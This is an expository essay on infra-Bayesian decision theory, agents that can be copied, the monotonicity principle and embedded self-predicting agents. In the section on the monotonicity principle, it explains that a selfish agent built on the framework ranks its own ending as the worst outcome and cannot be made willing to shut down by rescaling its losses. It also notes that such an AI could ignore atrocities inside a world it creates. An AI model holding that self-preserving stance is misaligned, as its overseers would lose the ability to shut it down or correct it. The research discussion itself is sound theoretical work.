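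Kosoy compares this to Newcomb's problem, where the content of the box is correlated with a choice the agent has yet to make, but the robots' world needs no predictor. The connection between the later act and the earlier observation comes entirely from counting the robots afterwards. A robot already in s₁ can't improve its position by favoring act a, and the act doesn't make a good earlier landing more likely.

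The average over late robots is a questionable aim because the definition allows an act to leave no robots at all. Suppose that landing in s₀ is good and landing in s₁ is bad, and that every robot that lands in s₀ makes one copy while every robot that lands in s₁ ends itself. The expected population stays the same, and every surviving robot remembers only good landings, even though half of all landings were bad. An agent that judged its policy by the average surviving history would consider this policy perfect.

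### Planning for the worst hypothesis

Kosoy's proposed remedy is infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed with Alex Appel. AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on AI risk, introduces it as a response to two difficulties: the real world may not match any hypothesis the agent can consider, and the environment may simulate the agent's future actions and treat the agent better or worse now because of them.

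In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains the basic rule. Instead of one probability distribution, a hypothesis is a whole set of them. The agent works out the expected utility of a policy under every distribution in the set, takes the lowest figure, and chooses the policy for which that figure is highest:

choose π to maximize min E_P[U | π], with the minimum over all P in the set.

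For example, if the agent knows only that a gamble pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7, the gamble's worst-case value is 0.4, so the agent prefers a guaranteed 0.5. It chooses as if an adversary picked the distribution. Wyeth and Hutter's agent treated the probability missing from AIXI's predictions in a similar way. Kosoy says much of the theory of reinforcement learning carries over to this setting, including bounds on how much a learner loses compared with the best policy.

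The rule needs a trick to work for Newcomb's problem. The adversary guesses the agent's policy, and the environment responds to the guess as a predictor would. If the agent then acts differently from the guess, it gets the best possible reward, which Kosoy calls "Nirvana". An adversary trying to minimize the agent's reward will therefore avoid guessing wrong.

| Agent takes | Adversary guesses one box | Adversary guesses two boxes | Worst case |
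|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Two boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box without needing to estimate the predictor's accuracy. Nirvana never happens, and is in the calculation only to rule out cases where the predictor's guess and the agent's choice don't match.

For the robots, the adversary picks a moment and guesses the policy that all the robots follow until then. The hypothesis computes how the population grows under that policy and draws one robot at random from those that exist at the chosen moment. The agent then goes through that robot's history one observation at a time. It gets Nirvana if it departs from the guessed policy. It also gets Nirvana after the chosen moment, so the adversary has little to gain by picking an early moment.

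This deals with the shifting shares in the first example, because the set contains one distribution for each moment. The shares of 1/2 at step 2 and 1/3 at step 3 both fit the same hypothesis. It also deals with the second example. An agent considering the policy c, a, c, a expects two thirds of its landings to be in s₀, because the adversary will have guessed that policy.

Kosoy argues that an average robot will learn this hypothesis, assuming that it is learnable at all, and will do nearly as well as the hypothesis promises. The rest is conjecture:

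- Kosoy expects that the promised result equals the best average that any policy could achieve, and says that this still needs checking.
- Kosoy thinks that ordinary Bayesian learners most probably cannot learn such environments.
- The same conclusions should hold, in Kosoy's view, for any fixed way of weighting the robots, so an agent's theory of knowledge would not have to settle how to count minds.

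The last conjecture is weaker than it sounds. With separate draws of 1 or 3, a typical robot remembers a 3 in three quarters of its draws if every robot has the same weight, but in half of them if each robot's weight is divided among its successors. Changing the weighting changes which robots are typical, and those robots have learned different things because their memories differ. Each group may well be rational by its own standard, but a designer who wants the population to do well still has to decide whose results to look at.

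A more basic objection is that assuming the worst seems arbitrary, or just gloomy. Kosoy has suggested a possible defense based on learnability. A set of hypotheses is learnable under a decision rule if one way of behaving does almost as well as possible whichever hypothesis is true, provided the agent cares enough about the distant future. Some natural sets of hypotheses are learnable under the worst-case rule, and under a related family of rules. The same seems true of rules that in effect assume a cooperative world, though Kosoy does not find them very interesting. It is not true of many other rules. If nobody can find further rules that allow learning, learnability would be an argument for planning for the worst, but Kosoy lists this as an open problem.

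### Memories as states

One reader doubted that the robots' situation needed a new theory and proposed treating each robot's entire memory as its state. A robot that remembers s₀s₁ then becomes two robots, one that remembers s₀s₁s₀ and one that remembers s₀s₁s₁. The probability that a random robot's memory begins with s₀s₁s₁ is 1/2 at step 2 and 2/3 at step 3. These probabilities don't contradict each other, because the share of robots with such a memory can change over time, just as the share of left-handed people in a town can.

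Kosoy replied that the model already did this, because the robots remember their histories. An observer can easily calculate the share of robots with each memory at each step. A robot has a harder task, because it has only one stream of observations and needs a hypothesis about where the stream comes from. Kosoy agreed that the reader's method would be necessary if the environment could erase memories, since a robot's memory would then no longer match what had happened to it.

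The reader also objected that no actual robot has these probabilities, because each robot knows its own history. To clarify the idea, the reader offered a version of the lottery in which an agent gambles until it wins and then copies itself. Looking back, its copies would find that gambling had led to winning more often than the real odds imply.

Kosoy and the reader turned out to have different rewards in mind. The reader distinguished "worldly" rewards, which are added up over all the robots as they occur, from "selfish" ones, which depend on the history a robot remembers. Kosoy's model uses selfish rewards, and the reader then withdrew the objection.

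The distinction changes how the policies compare in the example with acts a, b and c. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 each time it takes act c and lands in s₀. Both policies make the population grow equally fast, and half of the robots land in s₀ each time, so the worldly total is the same. A branching decision process would rank the policies equally, without needing experienced probabilities. With selfish rewards, following c with a looks twice as good as following it with b, because a robot that has landed in s₀ makes a copy that remembers the reward from before it existed, and the average counts the reward for both robots. Briggs and Nolan's diners faced the same choice in deciding whether one slice of pie, eaten before a division, had fed one person or a hundred.

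## Agents that do not take their own existence for granted, from 2021

Kosoy's robots predict what they will see next, but they never consider whether they exist. Most theories of learning have the same limit, because they define an agent by the acts it takes and the observations it receives. Each of the agent's hypotheses gives probabilities for the next observation, based on its acts and observations so far. If the agent never came into existence, there would be no observations to predict, so it can't state that possibility as a hypothesis. AIXI can give some probability to its own end, at least if missing probability is interpreted as death. But its hypotheses can't cover what happened before its first observation, or why it had one.

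People benefit from reasoning about their origins. The theory of evolution, for example, explains why people exist and also predicts that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. As Kosoy told AXRP, an ordinary agent can't reason this way, because events before its own existence are undefined for it.

The same agent has trouble with physics, because physical laws describe fields and particles, not the pixels of its camera. It has to add "bridge rules" that translate one into the other. These rules are complicated, and they distort its judgment of which hypotheses are simple. Suppose somebody throws a towel over the camera. The hypothesis that a constant of nature changes when every pixel is black is only slightly longer than the agent's usual hypothesis, so the agent takes it seriously. A physicist would dismiss it, because there is no reason for the laws of nature to depend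 on one camera.

In Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism, published in 2021, the agent's hypotheses describe the world from outside rather than from the agent's own point of view. The agent then tries to locate itself by working out where the world runs the agent's source code.

### Answers, worlds and the bridge between them

A hypothesis in this theory covers both mathematics and physics. The mathematical part is a set Γ, each member of which assigns an output to every program under consideration. Most members get some outputs wrong. For example, one might include 7 × 9 = 63 and another 7 × 9 = 16. If there are two programs and each returns 0 or 1, Γ has four members. Programs that run forever are also assigned an output, which is harmless because nothing in the world could contradict it.

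The physical part is a set Φ of possible worlds. Each world is a complete history of the universe, described in whatever terms the hypothesis uses, such as quantum fields or tennis balls. The hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over pairs of answers and worlds, and the agent plans for the worst distribution in the set. The pairs link the two parts. If a computer is about to display the result of a calculation, the agent may know neither the result nor what the screen will show, but still know that they will match.

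The bridge transform uses such a hypothesis to work out which programs the world runs. Informally, the world runs a program if a different output from the program would make the world look different. To make this exact, the transform attaches to each pair a set α, which contains the members of Γ that the physical facts leave open. The world runs a program if every member of α gives that program the same output.

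When no probabilities are involved, α must contain the true answers, and replacing the true answers with any other member of α must give a pair that the hypothesis still allows. One example is an agent that has no idea whether a single program returns 0 or 1.

| Hypothesis | World does not run the program, α = {0, 1} | World runs the program, α = {0} or {1} |
|---|---|---|
| The screen shows the output | Excluded | Allowed |
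| The screen is blank whatever the output | Allowed | Allowed |

In the first row, α can't be {0, 1}, because if the output is 0 and the screen shows 0, changing the output to 1 gives a mismatch, which the hypothesis forbids. In the second row, the change makes no difference to the screen, so the world need not be running the program, though it still might be. Kosoy allows for this because any description of the world may be a coarse version of a finer one, which may contain programs that the coarse one leaves out.

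With probabilities, the test gives a minimum probability that the program runs. Suppose the screen lights up with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.3 if it is 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 for a lit screen and 0.1 for a dark one, or 0.4 in total. Kosoy and Appel proved that this overlap is the highest probability the transform allows for the program not running, so the program runs with probability at least 0.6.

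The transform also shows why the theory needs sets of distributions. If the agent instead gave each output a probability of exactly 1/2, changing every 0 to a 1 would contradict its beliefs even if the screen stayed blank. The transform would therefore count the program as running, and with a single distribution it would always count almost every program as running.

### How the agent finds itself

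The agent's source code is also a program, which takes a history of acts and observations as input and returns the next act. If the world runs this program on a history, the agent exists and has lived through that history. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent supposes first that it would lift its left arm on seeing one, and then that it would lift its right. If the world looks different in the two cases, the hypothesis does predict this.

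A hypothesis may contain no copies of the agent, one copy or several. If it contains none, the agent's policy makes no difference, so the agent can ignore that hypothesis when it chooses. Theories that make the agent's existence likely therefore have more influence on its choices, which is how the agent can use a theory of its own origin. A hypothesis under which the world runs the agent on every possible history, whatever the agent does, also usually has little influence.

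The agent chooses by comparing whole policies. As in functional decision theory, it supposes that its source code returns what the policy prescribes wherever the world runs it, but it takes responsibility only for histories that the world has really run it through. If someone starts a copy with invented memories, the agent treats that copy's acts as outside its control. Otherwise it could never trust its own memory, and so could never learn. An agent still counts as continuous after a gap in time, such as sleep, if its history is intact, and the same test seems to accept a faithful copy.

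Kosoy and Appel proved that this procedure agrees with the ordinary one when an ordinary hypothesis is true and the world runs the agent only on the history it lives through. The two procedures can differ if a predictor simulates the agent in situations that never arise, because a selfish agent of this kind counts what happens to the simulation as happening to itself. Neal's participant can't tell whether they are the real chooser or the simulated one. For an agent of this kind, that question would not arise, because both are the same program running on the same input.

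### Why more must never be worse

Kosoy and Appel's agent tries to minimize a loss that depends on which computations the world runs and what they output, whereas an ordinary agent's reward depends on what it observes. A selfish agent of this kind might want the world to run the agent's source code on the inputs it would receive in a nice bath. An unselfish one might care about the computations that make up other people. Either agent would value a perfect simulation of something as much as the thing itself.

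The bridge transform puts a strong restriction on this loss. Kosoy illustrated it with an agent that has no memory and only two possible experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The world can run the agent's response to red, its response to green, both or neither. Whatever the agent's tastes, its loss L must satisfy

L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both)

L(neither) ≥ L(green only) ≥ L(both).

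Running neither is therefore the worst case, and running both is the best. This is the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations never makes a world worse.

Trying to build an agent that likes green rooms and hates red ones shows where the inequalities come from. Under the transform, it is always possible that the world runs more programs than the agent knows about, and the agent plans for the worst. For each case, it therefore acts on the highest loss found in that case or in any case where more programs are running.

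| What the world is known to run | Intended loss | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 5 |
| Red only | 5 | 5 |
| Green only | −5 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The losses in the last column obey both inequalities, but the intended losses do not. The agent has no reason to prevent a red room, because the red experience might be happening somewhere anyway. It also prefers both rooms to neither, though its designer meant it to be indifferent. Kosoy and Appel proved that replacing the intended losses with those in the last column never changes the agent's worst-case expected loss, so a designer may as well choose a loss that obeys the principle from the start.

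For a selfish agent, it follows that ceasing to exist is the worst possible outcome and that an extra copy never does harm. Kosoy and Appel give one loss function with these properties. It assigns each history the agent lives through the loss of its worst possible continuation, then takes the lowest loss among the copies. Suppose a good second day brings a loss of 1 and a bad one brings a loss of 9. If the agent ceases to exist after the first day, its loss is 9. If one copy has a good second day and another has a bad one, the loss is 1.

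Unlike AIXI's preference for or against death, this ranking does not depend on where the designer sets the zero. Adding a constant to every loss also adds it to the loss from ending, so ending still ranks last. So a designer can't use the scale of the losses to make a selfish agent willing to shut down.

### Worlds worse than nothing

Unselfish agents face a similar restriction. They must treat the destruction of everything they care about as the worst outcome, and they can never regard the creation of another, disconnected world as making things worse. On AXRP, Kosoy called the principle "the weirdest and most controversial, unclear thing about the whole framework". People can imagine worlds that are worse than no world at all, and Kosoy regarded this apparent conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection to the theory. Kosoy's short answer was "I don't know" when a reader asked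 how the theory could then describe humans.

Of several possible responses, Kosoy and Appel thought the most plausible was that a perfect physicalist must obey the principle but humans are not perfect physicalists. We had no evolutionary reason to be perfect physicalists, and people long regarded human minds as special. Other possibilities were that the mathematics is wrong somewhere, or that we have to accept the principle and change our preferences.

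Their other suggestion is that an agent has never died before, so a cautious agent gives some probability to an afterlife and therefore ranks death above the worst case. An apparent wish to die would then be a belief that something better may follow. This may fit some people, but it misdescribes someone who expects death to be the end and wants it to be.

Kosoy and Appel also asked how much damage the principle would do if an AI used it while acting for a human. The AI would choose wrongly when choosing between destroying everything and a future worse than destruction, but by then something would already have gone badly wrong. A subtler case is an AI that serves several people by giving each a separate world. Alice's world might contain atrocities against Bob, and the AI would not count them against the plan. They thought serious harm was unlikely in practice, but said the question needed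 more careful analysis.

### Allowing a program not to run

In 2025, Ogren published a version of the theory without the monotonicity principle, using mathematics by Kosoy. This version replaces the original, "liberal" bridge transform with a "conservative" one. The liberal transform keeps every α that the hypothesis allows, including those in which the world runs extra programs for no reason. The conservative transform starts from the cases in which as little as possible is running, then adds the cases that result from changing the answers within α, and the mixtures of these cases. In the example of the blank screen, the liberal transform allows both {0, 1} and {0}. The conservative transform allows only {0, 1}, so the agent can conclude that the world does not run the program.

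An agent can then act on the intended losses in the table of red and green rooms. It can try to prevent a red room and prefer its own end to living in one. The theory no longer fixes how ending ranks against other outcomes, so the designer must assign it a value, as in ordinary expected utility theory.

The agent's hypotheses must still obey some rules. The agent can't be sure that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the world computes 7 × 9. If the output of one program determines whether another runs, the world must run the first program too. Logically equivalent programs must either all run or none do. Ogren proved that the conservative transform always produces hypotheses that obey these rules, and that it can produce every such hypothesis.

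The change does not fit well with learning, which is why Kosoy and Appel rejected a similar repair in 2021. Under the liberal transform, learning more about mathematics or physics only narrows down what the world might be running, but under the conservative transform it can bring back a possibility that the agent had excluded. In Ogren's example, there is one possible physical world and a program whose output the agent knows nothing about. Under the conservative transform, the agent first concludes that the world definitely does not run the program. If it then learns the output, it concludes that the world does run the program.

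Nobody has yet proved that an agent using either transform would learn well. Kosoy told AXRP that the original work contained no bounds on the agent's losses, though simple ones seemed possible to prove. For example, if a harmless experiment could reveal which world the agent is in, the agent should do as well as if it had known from the start. Ogren calls the missing link with learning theory the biggest gap in the theory. Kosoy also thinks the old principle still reflects a limit on learning, because an agent can find out that a program is running but can't become confident that one is not. A conservative agent may therefore prefer that a program not run but be unable to confirm that it isn't running.

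### Does a second copy count?

The set α shows only whether the physical facts settle a program's output on a given input, not how many times the world runs the program. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked about a universe with one copy of a person and another with ten. Kosoy answered that the number of identical copies doesn't matter and isn't even well defined.

Kosoy argues that copies of an AI are distinct only if they observe different things. Two servers running the same AI in separate rooms look like two copies, and moving them into one room doesn't seem to change that. But a single computer could calculate every byte twice to guard against errors, or just have thicker wires. At some point it becomes unclear whether there are two copies or one, and Kosoy sees no general way to draw the line.

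In Yudkowsky's lottery, this means that a trillion identical winners count as one. Yudkowsky worried that freak experiences in a huge universe would then count as much as ordinary ones. Kosoy and Appel's agent is not paralyzed by this, because a universe where everything happens regardless of what it does gives it little reason to choose one act over another. It therefore acts as if its choices matter, though this does not settle what it should expect.

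An identical copy can still be useful as a backup, because the program keeps running if either copy survives. But while the first copy is running safely, the second adds nothing, as under Lewis's weaker wish.

The program in the earlier example can stay (payoff 6), fork (payoff 4 for each copy) or end. We treat these payoffs as losses with the sign reversed and assume that 0 is the lowest possible payoff. Kosoy and Appel's loss function depends only on the best-off copy, but Kosoy noted that a sum over programs could also satisfy the monotonicity principle.

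| Act | Ordinary total | Best-off copy | Sum over distinct histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fork, and both copies see the same things | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Fork, and the copies see different things | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program may refuse to fork, even though extra copies never make an outcome worse, because forking also removes the history worth 6. If one copy received 7, the best-off rule would favor forking even if the other received nothing.

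Summing over distinct histories also gives an odd result, since painting the copies' walls different colors raises the value of forking from 4 to 8. Kosoy's argument about thick wires is a good reason not to count hardware, but counting histories puts just as much weight on a single changed pixel. Ogren's version permits many more ways to score several copies, including some in which an extra copy makes things worse, but it doesn't determine which one to use.

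The theory does remove the conflict between selfish copies that troubled Dai. A "selfish" loss refers to the agent's source code, which all the copies share, so a copy in a red room and a copy in a green room want the same thing. In the earlier example of a single button that gives one copy 1 and takes 2 from the other, both copies want it left alone if the theory sums over distinct histories, and both want it pressed under the best-off rule. The theory therefore can't express the preference of someone who cares about the copy in this room and not the one next door.

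### An agent that predicts its own acts

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) includes the agent in its own model of the world while keeping acts and observations in the theory. The paper extends AIXI so that each hypothesis is a whole "universe", which assigns probabilities to the agent's acts as well as its observations. The agent updates its beliefs after both, so its own act is evidence about which universe it is in, and it chooses as an evidential decision theorist would.

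Suppose an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma assigns probability 0.45 to the universe where both players cooperate, 0.45 to the one where both defect, and 0.05 to each of the two where only one cooperates. Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent cooperates, it expects the other player to cooperate with probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, so cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If it defects, it expects the other player to defect with probability 0.9, so defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. An agent that kept its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the other player would expect the other to cooperate with probability 0.5 whatever it did itself, so it would value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2.

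Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions, including those about itself, converge to the truth if its beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give every history at least some fixed fraction of its true probability. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, and what the agent does depends on its predictions. AIXI does not meet it, because AIXI considers only universes that a computer could simulate, and no computer can run AIXI.

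Their solution is a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that can query the predictor itself. They prove that such a predictor exists, so agents that use it can predict one another without an endless regress of predictions about predictions. Over time, the agents settle into approximate equilibria in which each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. These equilibria can include cooperation between twins.

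A further theorem explains why an agent would believe in such similarity. A universe in which two agents share a program has a shorter description than one in which they run unrelated programs of the same length, so an agent that favors short descriptions starts out with linked beliefs about itself and its environment. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this holds for every version of the simplicity weighting they consider, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong for some pairs of policy and environment. The theorem doesn't imply that the link is strong for any particular pair of real AI systems.

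Infra-Bayesian physicalism still lacks convergence results like these. But the agent in the theory that has them predicts itself while taking its own existence for granted. Every universe it considers is a stream of its own actions and observations, so it can't represent what came before the stream or the possibility that the stream never existed.

The model of several agents also begins with a fixed list of k agents, each with its own acts, observations and rewards, and no act can lengthen the list. Meulemans and colleagues also set aside the possibility that an agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy. A modeler could imitate a fork by putting the future copy on the list from the start and leaving it idle until the moment of copying, but would then have to pick in advance which of the two streams the original's rewards follow.
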